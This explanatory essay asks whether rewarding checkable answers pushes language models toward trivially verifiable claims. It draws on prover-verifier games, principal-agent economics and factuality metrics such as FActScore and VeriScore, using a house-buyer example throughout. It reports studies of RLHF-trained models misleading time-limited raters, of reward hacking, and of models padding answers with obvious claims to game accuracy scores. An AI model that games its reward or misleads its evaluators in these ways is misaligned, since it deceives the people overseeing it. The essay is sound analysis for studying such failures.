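# Does rewarding checkability push AI toward easily verified but less useful answers?

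## What it means to reward an AI for checkable answers

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model's answers are scored and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score can come from a person, another model or a program, and it can only reflect what that scorer can detect. Arithmetic is easy to check, but a person scoring an answer about medicine or money often can't tell whether it is right. Developers have therefore tried to make answers easier to check, for instance by rewarding models for quoting sources or by scoring each factual claim separately. A model trained this way may learn to favour claims that are easy to check, whether or not the person asking needs them.

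Suppose a home buyer asks an AI adviser for ten sentences about a house that costs £15,000 less than similar ones on the street and has a damp patch on the back wall. Sentences about the floor area and past sale prices are easy to check, because the buyer can measure the house and look up the prices in a public register. The sentence "Fixing the damp will cost more than the discount saves" is harder to check, because it depends on what lies behind the plaster, how the water got in and what local builders charge. It is a hard-to-check judgment, meaning a statement about importance, cause or risk, or a piece of advice, that a quick look at a source can't settle. It may be the only one of the ten sentences that should change what the buyer does.

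### Training by ratings

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people to rate or compare answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three easily confused things: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what the reward model predicts, which is what the training optimises.

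So an answer can earn reward for apparent support, meaning features that make it look well founded to raters, whether or not the evidence bears it out. Citations are the obvious example. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous search-equipped models and picked the better answer. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model split the answers into claims and judge whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. In their statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. These correlations come from votes on finished systems, not from training, and answers with many citations may also win for other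 reasons.

Other raters seem harder to fool. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations did no better than one, and random citations lowered trust. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. Other things equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second, much smaller dataset, annotators with PhD-level training marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. The difference is probably due to who was rating. But raters with access to a source may not open it. In the small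 qualitative study *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators seemed to think more sources made an answer more credible, and an answer with 48 missing links still scored near the top of the scale.

Training on such ratings may also make a model better at fooling people, but the best-known experiment on this has a serious problem. Wen and colleagues trained a small open model to answer questions about long passages, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer. After training, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, although the answers were barely more often correct. In one setup, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%.

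In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained saw a truncated version that, in 86–88% of cases, didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it couldn't learn to answer correctly. When they reran one setup with the full text, a newer model and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. They didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. How strong that incentive is in an ordinary training run remains unclear.

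### Checkability

Checkability is how reliably a given checker, with limited time and skill, can tell whether an answer or claim is correct. The verifier is the person, model or program whose verdict feeds into the reward. The idea comes from complexity theory, where an "interactive proof" is an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak, trusted verifier. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied this idea and its two conditions to machine learning in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Completeness means that when the right verdict is yes, some prover can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that no prover can trick the verifier into a yes when the right verdict is no.

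Either condition is trivial to meet alone, because a verifier that accepts everything is perfectly complete and one that rejects everything is perfectly sound. In the home buyer's case, completeness fails when the buyer cannot confirm a correct sentence about the damp. Soundness fails when the buyer accepts a wrong sentence because it comes with an official-looking link.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the conditions to language models, but built correctness into completeness: their model must answer every question correctly, and the verifier must accept every answer. The definition in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves that demand out, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs on the others. Write π(x) for the model's answer to question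 x, and v = 1 when the verifier accepts. Then:

- Completeness: for every x, if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every possible answer z, if z is incorrect, then v(x, z) = 0.

This version is more useful here because it separates being checkable from being correct. No real verifier satisfies it perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues settle for one that accepts most correct solutions and few of the wrong ones written to fool it, which makes checkability a matter of degree.

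Whether an answer is checkable also depends on who checks it and how long they have. Kirchner and colleagues gave their human judges 45 seconds per maths solution, and a judge with an hour might well have given different verdicts. Their method worked with verifier models that had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another before accepting its answer. The verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, because it lacked the knowledge to judge the replies.

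More time doesn't simply fix this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contains a bound for a true statement and an honest prover. If the check takes up to K rounds, the chance that the verifier ends by accepting is at least

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K,

where a is the chance that the prover's reply in that round is adequate and c the chance that the verifier carries out the check properly. Suppose both are 95% and the check takes five rounds. The guaranteed chance of confirming a true statement is then only about 60%. A hard-to-check judgment tends to need many rounds, so a fallible checker may well reject it even when it is true.

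### Three ways of paying for it

Developers have good reason to reward checkability. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions optimised only for the right answer. There are three broad methods of rewarding checkability.

One way to do this is to reward quotations and citations. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers with a passage quoted from a web page. Raters took the passage into account when choosing between answers. A rater can read the passage and decide whether it supports the answer without knowing the subject. The home buyer would get a sale price together with the line from the register.

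Another method is to score the answer in pieces. A program or model splits it into factual claims and checks each one against sources. Claim precision is the share of claims that the check finds supported. If the answer has to do more than state facts, developers can instead use a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. Each criterion is marked as met or not met, and the weighted results give the score. A rubric for the house might include "states the floor area", "gives the last sale price" and "mentions the damp". The answer gets credit only for what the rubric's writer thought to include.

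The remaining method is to train against a weaker verifier. Developers train a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then reward a larger model for correct solutions that the small model rates as convincing. Developers also reward the larger model, in a separate role, for wrong solutions that the small model rates as convincing, and use these in the small model's next round of training. Nobody has to decide in advance what good evidence looks like, but Kirchner and colleagues did need to know the right answers. They had them because they used grade-school maths problems, whereas the damp question has no answer key.

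### Checkable, supported, true and useful

Each of these four properties can occur without the others, as the house example shows. They usually occur together, though, which is why it is tempting to reward one and expect the rest. In the example, the verifier is the buyer, who has one free evening and an internet connection.

| Sentence from the adviser | Checkable | Apparently supported | True | Useful |
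|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The house last sold for £240,000." No source; the register has £204,000. | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The damp is only condensation." Links to three general articles about condensation; the real cause is a leaking pipe. | No | Yes | No | No |
| "The last owners liked the house better in summer than in winter." They did, but never told anyone. | No | No | Yes | No |
| "The damp will cost more than the discount." No source; the repair comes to £200 less than the discount. | No | No | No | Yes |

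People most often get the sale price case wrong. A false claim can still be checkable, which is how the buyer can catch it. The last row needs some defending because its sentence turned out to be false. But it was off by £200, and a buyer who read it would have sent for a damp specialist before signing. If the repair had cost £20,000, the sentence would have been true and just as hard to check that evening. A specialist with a moisture meter could have checked a good part of it in an hour.

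Menick and colleagues made some of the same distinctions. Their raters marked separately whether an answer was plausible, supported and true, and they warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Usefulness is harder to build into a score. Raters choosing the better of two whole answers can consider it as far as they notice it, but checking individual claims against sources doesn't measure it.

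### The streetlight

The usual image for this worry is an old joke, which Garson O'Toole (2013), in *Joke: I'm looking here because the light is better*, traced to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. Around midnight, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square. The man says he lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is looking in the square because "the light's better up here". In later versions, he is a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight. In a Persian tale of uncertain date, the folk figure Nasreddin searches the yard for a ring he lost in a dark room.

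In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on the behavioural sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to describe a mistake that he thought spoiled a good deal of research. He called it "the principle of the drunkard's search". Noam Chomsky later used the drunk more sympathetically to describe science in general, which he said looks where the light is because it has no other choice. The two readings differ on whether the searcher has an alternative. The man in Copley Square does, since he knows where he dropped the money. In AI training, the streetlight effect means that a model gives answers that are easy to check instead of more useful ones. This is a fault only if the model could have given a worthwhile answer that was harder to check.

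People worry about three failures, one of which is that rewarding checkability leads the AI to favour claims that are easy to check. The buyer's ten sentences fill up with the floor area, the tax band, the distance to the station and four past sale prices, all correct.

Another failure is omitting hard judgments. Without the new reward, the model would have included the sentence about the damp. It leaves that sentence out because there is no source to cite for it, which puts the score at risk. Under a ten-sentence limit, each failure makes the other more likely. They can also occur separately. A model with no length limit could add many easy facts and still mention the damp, and one with a strict rule about sources could omit the damp and add nothing in its place.

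A checkable answer can still mislead. Suppose an adviser tells a house buyer that two houses on the same street sold for £30,000 more last year, and links to the sales register. The buyer confirms both sales in five minutes. But the adviser leaves out that both houses had just had new roofs and full damp treatment, so the buyer concludes that the house they are considering is a bargain. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. Checking each sentence separately won't catch it, because each one is true.

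## The argument that such a reward neglects judgments that are hard to check

The worry about the house buyer's adviser is one instance of a general argument, which economists made about teachers and builders decades before anyone applied it to AI. It has four premises:

1. Part of an answer's value lies in hard-to-check judgments.
2. How easy a sentence is to check is a poor guide to how much it is worth.
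3. The reward gives credit only for what the verifier checks.
4. The answer has limited room, and the model has limited effort to put into it.

If all four are true, training gradually replaces judgments with facts. The model produces many answers during training, and those with more checkable facts score higher. A judgment adds nothing to the score and takes up a sentence that could have stated a checkable fact. Since checkability is a poor guide to a sentence's value, some of the judgments that disappear are more useful to the reader than the facts that replace them. The model's answers then score higher but are worse than they could have been. This can happen even if every sentence is true and the model has no intention of pleasing the verifier.

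### How well the premises hold up

Many questions, unlike requests for advice, call for no judgment. A buyer who asks what a house last sold for wants a number, so rewarding checkable answers to that question rewards good ones. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, developers should turn a task into one that a program can score whenever they can, but open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to convert this way. Most of the guide's own example tasks were chosen partly because a program could score them. So the streetlight effect can begin before training, when developers pick what to train on.

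Ease of checking and value probably go together to some extent. Public registers list sale prices because buyers want them, and facts that many people need tend to end up somewhere public. But the argument holds even if the match is only imperfect, and no register records the state of one particular back wall. Easy checks are also often weak. According to *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers who can't test whether an answer is correct can often test for something every correct answer must have, such as the right format. An answer that fails is wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. Checking the floor area in a report on the house does little to show whether the report is good, because most bad reports will also get it right.

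A rubric comes closest to giving credit only for what the verifier checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this formula for the reward:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Suppose the items in the house rubric (floor area, last sale price, a mention of the damp) have equal weights. An answer that meets all three scores 1, and it scores no higher if it adds that the repair will cost more than the discount. An answer that meets the first two but never mentions the damp still scores two-thirds. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes this as a trade-off, because averaging over many items can even out the verifier's mistakes but partial credit can reward incomplete answers.

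Few developers rely only on a reward like this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that automatic checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality and recommends them as a complement to human ratings. A rater who compares whole answers can give credit for the sentence about the damp. In practice, the premise describes one part of the reward, and a lot depends on how strongly that part influences the model compared with everything else that shapes it.

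The buyer limited the answer's length by asking for ten sentences. Other limits are less strict. Developers usually cap the length of answers during training, every sentence takes computing power, and readers eventually stop reading. A model can often write more, but whether that makes room for the judgments that are hard to check depends on how much the extra length burdens the reader.

### Teachers and building contractors

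The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, put the argument into mathematical form. In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure at least roughly and others not at all. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to teach what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the critics could well be right. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for the worker's time.

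They used the same idea to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and commercial construction contracts often have one. A homeowner can easily tell whether the work finished on time, but can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those things, and a contractor on a fixed fee will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it however the homeowner likes, the best contract has no bonus. Even a small one would make the contractor spend all their time on finishing quickly.

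That is an extreme result. It depends on the contractor having no preference about how to divide the hours until there is money in it. In the more general version of the model, the best reward for the measurable task rises and falls with this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more of the measurable task and a little more of the unmeasurable one. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on the measurable task makes it for the worker to do more of the unmeasurable one. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasurable task gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for the measurable task shrinks. If the unmeasurable task matters enough, that reward can be zero or negative.

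A noisy measurement does much less harm than a missing one. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, considers an employer who gets a noisy signal of every task, where the signals are right on average. If the worker doesn't mind risk, and costs grow in a regular way with effort, the best reward for each task is its true value divided by the same constant, so the reward doesn't favour any task over another. By the same reasoning, a rough score for the sentence about the damp would be worth having if its errors cancelled out. But they might not, because a hurried buyer may consistently prefer whichever verdict sounds better supported.

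### The same argument for AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the model to AI training. An answer has N qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and good judgment, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The AI has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the qualities. More effort always improves a quality, but by less and less. Each quality has a true weight w, which is how much it matters to the person the AI is working for, and each quality that the evaluation covers also has a reward weight r. Wang and Huang assume that the AI behaves as if it were maximising a weighted total of all the qualities, with these effective weights:

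- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w for a quality it misses

λ (lambda) is the pull of the reward, and lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the AI weighs everything much as the person would. Near 1, almost nothing counts except the reward. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how an AI behaves with and without evaluation.

They prove that the AI never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into a quality the evaluation misses, and normally puts in less, so the answer is worth less than the best one available. The ratio of a quality's effective weight to its true weight is 1 − λ for missed qualities and higher for covered ones, because the reward adds to their weight. At the AI's preferred split, the last bit of effort brings the same weighted return on every quality, since otherwise moving it would raise the total. If a missed quality got more effort than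 in the ideal answer, its return on the last bit of effort would be lower than in that answer. The returns on all the other qualities would then have to be lower too, because their ratios are at least as high, so they would all get more effort as well, which the budget doesn't allow.

Wang and Huang chose axioms that they thought no alignment researcher would deny, and the ones behind this proof are indeed hard to dispute: quality has several dimensions, evaluation can't cover them all, training changes behaviour and resources run out. But the proof also needs two assumptions that aren't on that list. The first is that effort on one quality does nothing for any other. The second, built into λ, is that the AI already divides its effort perfectly when λ = 0, so within this model an incomplete reward can only make things worse. That assumption doesn't suit an AI that gave poor advice before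 the reward was introduced. Such an AI might well give better advice afterwards, even with some distortion.

Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. *reward-lens* (2026) turns their idea into software that takes a list of qualities and a list of evaluation questions and flags the qualities that the questions cover least. If none of the questions concern honesty, for example, it flags honesty. But the software uses only these lists, not data on how a model behaves after training, so it doesn't test the theorem.

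### The house in numbers

Suppose the value of the ten sentences to the buyer is

value = √e₁ + 3√e₂

where e₁ is the number of sentences of checkable fact and e₂ the number of sentences of judgment. The square roots mean that the fourth sale price adds less than the first. The 3 means that, sentence for sentence, judgment is worth three times as much. The reward gives facts a weight of 1 and judgment a weight of 0.

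At λ = 0.5, the effective weight of facts is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the effective weight of judgment is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. With square-root returns, the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, here 1 to 2.25, so facts get 10 ÷ 3.25, or about 3.1 sentences. A fractional number of sentences makes sense as an average over many answers.

| Pull of the reward (λ) | Sentences of fact | Sentences of judgment | Value to the buyer |
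|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 9.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.65 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At λ = 0.5, the number of facts has tripled, but the answer has lost less than 4% of its value. Near the ideal split, one more fact is worth about as much as one more judgment, so replacing a judgment with a fact loses little value. The loss then grows quickly, reaching 42% at λ = 0.9. So even if an experiment finds that a reward changed the mix of sentences, the answers may not be much worse. The numbers are invented, and the size of the loss depends on them. If judgment were worth no more than fact, the loss at λ = 0.9 would be 23%.

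The example also shows that Wang and Huang are wrong to state that a covered quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. If the reward weight on facts is lowered to 0.8 and λ stays at 0.5, facts still get about 2.6 sentences when the ideal is 1, because judgment has lost even more of its weight. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its weight changes relative to the others.

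The table leaves out that training can also make a model more capable. Suppose that before training the model could manage only three sentences' worth of useful work, but divided it perfectly. Its answer would be worth about 5.5, slightly less than the lopsided ten-sentence answer at λ = 0.9. A buyer would be right to prefer the trained model, though one that divided ten sentences perfectly would be much better.

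### Objectives that leave something out

Wang and Huang's AI gives some weight to the person's interests, while the robot in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives them none. The person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources for something in its objective. The last row of the table is an example.

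They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best balance gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only ad revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, those two get about 7.1 each and the other two get nothing, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

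Their main theorem is more alarming. It assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what diminishing returns imply, and that some attribute left out of the objective can get bad enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off than any level you could name. The second condition probably limits how far the theorem applies to answers to questions. An answer can't contain fewer than zero sentences of judgment, so the buyer's loss stops growing when the value reaches 3.16. The loss could grow further if bad judgment replaced good, since a careless "no need for a survey" takes less effort than a careful look at the damp.

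Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The robot could leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged while it improves the rest, or the person could regularly update the objective to name the attributes that matter most at that point. These updates are guaranteed to bring improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. A developer could similarly check, between rounds of training, which kinds of sentence had gone missing and adjust the reward. But somebody has to notice that they are missing, which is difficult when every remaining sentence is correct.

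The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), makes a related argument about society as a whole. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, but trial and error can't be used to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. Goals we can measure are already easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap by letting people try a huge number of strategies. He thinks people will notice and fix faulty measures for a while, but that the system will eventually become too complex for that.

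Christiano's argument adds a trend over time to the multitask model, where the weights never change. If he is right, the hard-to-measure goals fall further behind as AI improves, and this might happen in AI-run research. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes the argument as a prediction of uneven progress and doubts that it is likely enough to be worth worrying about, but does not claim that any of the objections is decisive. Much seems to depend on whether getting better at measurable tasks also makes an AI better at hard-to-measure ones.

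### Objections and replies

**Facts and judgments may help each other.** An adviser that can find repair costs, read a survey and get the numbers right can better judge whether the damp outweighs the discount, so a reward for checkable facts might improve the judgments too. Economists call two tasks complements if effort on one lowers the cost of more effort on the other, and substitutes if it raises that cost, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative for complements, which raises the best reward for the measurable task. Wang and Huang accept that a missed quality can benefit from effort on a covered one, but argue that this shrinks the distortion without removing it. That seems right when the model's answers are compared with the ideal answer, but the judgments could easily be better than they were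 before training.

The objection holds only if facts make judgments easier to produce. It isn't enough for facts to make a judgment more useful to the buyer. In the contractor example, punctuality is worth nothing without careful work, and that link is what makes a bonus so damaging. Facts probably do make judgments easier to produce during research, but not during writing, because in a ten-sentence answer a sentence about the tax band leaves one fewer for the damp.

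*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from training. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same method but different questions and rewards. Some copies answered maths problems, and a program gave 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Others answered conversational questions, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole answer. Another language model then judged each model's answers to open-ended requests in the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The original model won 4.3% of the time, the copy trained on checked maths 29.9%, and the copy trained with whole-answer scores on conversational questions 61.2%.

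Rewarding only correct final answers made open-ended answers much better, which supports the objection, though some of that gain presumably came from a raw model learning to answer questions properly. A large gap still remained, and the reward accounts for part of it. When the researchers kept the same questions, mostly in science and engineering, but scored the whole answer instead of checking the final one, the win rate rose from 35.1% to 47.8%, while the maths scores barely changed. Whole-answer training on conversational questions also helped maths more than training on checked maths helped open-ended answers. It produced 79.2% accuracy on one maths test, almost the same as the 79.8% from training on checked maths.

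They also gave the copy with whole-answer training a second round on checked maths, which is closer to what developers worry about. Its win rate fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, but its score on a second conversational benchmark didn't fall. When the second round used checked science and engineering questions instead, the model lost almost nothing on either benchmark. This is weak evidence of harm, and none of these models had to choose between a fact and a judgment under a length limit.

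Length need not be fixed, and if the adviser can write thirty sentences, the facts don't have to displace judgments. Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers can also put in more effort overall when the pay is better, and answers do often get longer under rubric training. But longer answers take more time to read. In the house example at λ = 0.9, the adviser would need about 30 sentences to give the buyer as much value as ten well-chosen ones, even before counting the buyer's time, and only two or three of the 30 would be judgments. Extra length helps even less when the reward penalizes sentences the verifier can't confirm, because leaving out the judgment is then the safer choice at any length.

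**The reward can include a score for the whole answer.** Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the AI only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is, so nearly all of the answer's quality remains uncontrolled. I don't think this reply works even within their own model, where the AI also responds to a single weighted total. Control depends on how many qualities affect that total, and a good overall score could reflect all of them.

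The harder problem is that the scorer may not be able to tell a good judgment about the damp from a bad one that sounds good.

Even a reward that responded only roughly to good judgment would help a lot, though. If the overall score gave judgment a reward weight of 1, a third of its true weight, then at λ = 0.9 the split would become 4.1 sentences of fact and 5.9 of judgment, and the value would rise from 5.75 to 9.31. The results from Yin and colleagues also suggest this. A copy trained half on checked maths and half on conversational questions with whole-answer scores won 46.5% of the time, which is between the win rates for the two rewards used alone.

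Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, find that employers should put more resources into assessing the tasks that workers are more inclined to shirk. In the house example, that means paying an expert to assess the sentence about the damp before paying anyone to check a fourth sale price. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. One model could collect facts under a strict reward for checkability, and a second model without that reward could write the advice, though the second would lose some of the benefit of having done the research itself.

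**A weak incentive distorts less.** Holmstrom and Milgrom use this point to explain why companies give employees much weaker incentives than they give independent businesses. Fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the house example, a reward with a pull of 0.1 hardly hurts the buyer. But a weak reward may also do little to make answers more checkable, which is its purpose. The model doesn't include that benefit, so a developer can't use it to decide how strong the reward should be.

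A cap might work better than a weak reward. Saeedi and Shourideh (2026), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, study ratings of people who can spend effort on window dressing, which raises the measured result without adding value. Under certain conditions, the best system gives the same rating to all results above some threshold, or to all results below it. Extra facts aren't pure window dressing, but a developer could apply the idea by rewarding the first supported fact or two and nothing after that. In the house example, even at λ = 0.9, a cap of one sentence of fact restores the ideal split, and a cap of two gives a value of 9.90. But the developer would have to know roughly how many facts each question needs, and a buyer comparing two sound houses might want a dozen.

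## Accuracy scores that favour safe and trivial claims

In the multitask model, checkable fact is a single quantity that a reward can increase or decrease. In practice, developers first have to decide what counts as a fact and how to add the facts up. Many use claim precision, which an AI model can raise by becoming more accurate, but also by making fewer claims or claims that nobody would dispute.

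### How an answer becomes a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the method that most later ones build on. They asked language models for short biographies and scored each one in three steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. Look up each fact in a trusted source, here Wikipedia, and mark it as supported or not.
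3. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

A model's FActScore is the average of these results over all the questions it answered. Answers have to be split this finely because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. When people did the checking, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%.

Every fact has the same weight, so a birthplace counts as much as the discovery that made someone famous. The score doesn't penalise missing facts, and it ignores refusals. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, which presumably raised its score. Min and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards the end of a biography, so a model could improve its score by stopping early.

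Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use a formula that also counts how much an answer contains. If an answer makes T claims and the check supports S of them, then:

- precision: P = S ÷ T
- recall: R = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims the tested models made on each kind of question, so it reflects how much models usually write, which may have little to do with how much a particular question needs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing the group of models used to set K moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) adds that the formula doesn't identify which facts are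 missing.

Suppose the house buyer gets three answers. Answer A makes ten claims about the roof, the boundary, past sales and likely repairs, and the checker confirms seven. Answer B makes four claims along the lines of "the house has a front door". Answer C makes ten claims of that sort. With K = 10, the scores are:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
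| A | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision ranks B above A, but F1@10 reverses that order because B has only four of the expected ten supported claims. C scores higher than both, with a perfect score, even though it contains nothing useful to the buyer, because any supported claim counts towards recall.

Real systems also rank differently on the two measures. In the results *HalluLens* (2025) reports for 2024 models, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

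### Claims that the check can't settle

FActScore splits everything in an answer, including opinions, into separate claims. Of the 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined from the search engine Perplexity, five were subjective statements. A model trained on this score would learn to leave opinions out.

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' method, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to tie it to the real world. Advice, fiction and opinion therefore don't affect the score. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and uses a language model to check the claim against up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results back every part of it, and an inconclusive search counts the same as a contradiction.

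Inconclusive searches are common. When people checked 320 claims this way, they found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and nine contradicted, so nearly all the claims that lost marks were ones the search results didn't settle. The automatic check also seems too harsh. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

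How VeriScore treats a sentence in the house buyer's answer depends on its wording. "Get a damp specialist in before you sign" is advice, so VeriScore skips it. "Fixing the damp will cost more than the discount saves" describes a state of the world, so VeriScore may well extract it, find nothing about that particular wall and mark it unsupported. If so, adding the sentence to answer A would lower the precision from 0.70 to 0.64. Something similar can happen to explanations. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. The sentence loses its meaning if it is split up, and searches for long assertions like this often fail to find relevant documents.

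*Beyond Precision* (2026) tries to improve on accuracy scores by comparing an answer with facts drawn from outside sources and weighting those facts by relevance and importance. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that even weighted scores can't capture how the facts in an answer fit together, because they treat the answer as a flat list.

### Padding

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed how easy it is to produce answers like C. They trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write bad biographies, one version using obvious claims and the other repeating easy facts in different words. The ordinary model had a FActScore of 54%, compared with 83% for the version with obvious claims and 78% for the repetitive one. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82% after training on obvious claims.

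Their fix, also called Core, filters the claims between the splitting and checking steps. If one claim implies another, Core keeps only one of them. It also weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only what is true of almost any subject of that type, such as "this person exists". Claims that follow from these obvious statements drop out. Core then picks the compatible set of claims with the highest total weight and sends only those to the checker. With Core, the ordinary model scored 50%, the version with obvious claims 36%, the repetitive version 22% and the padded GPT-2 under 1%.

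Core doesn't measure whether a claim is useful, though. A claim about the house's council tax band would pass the filter because it isn't true of every house, and it would count as much as something the buyer needed to know.

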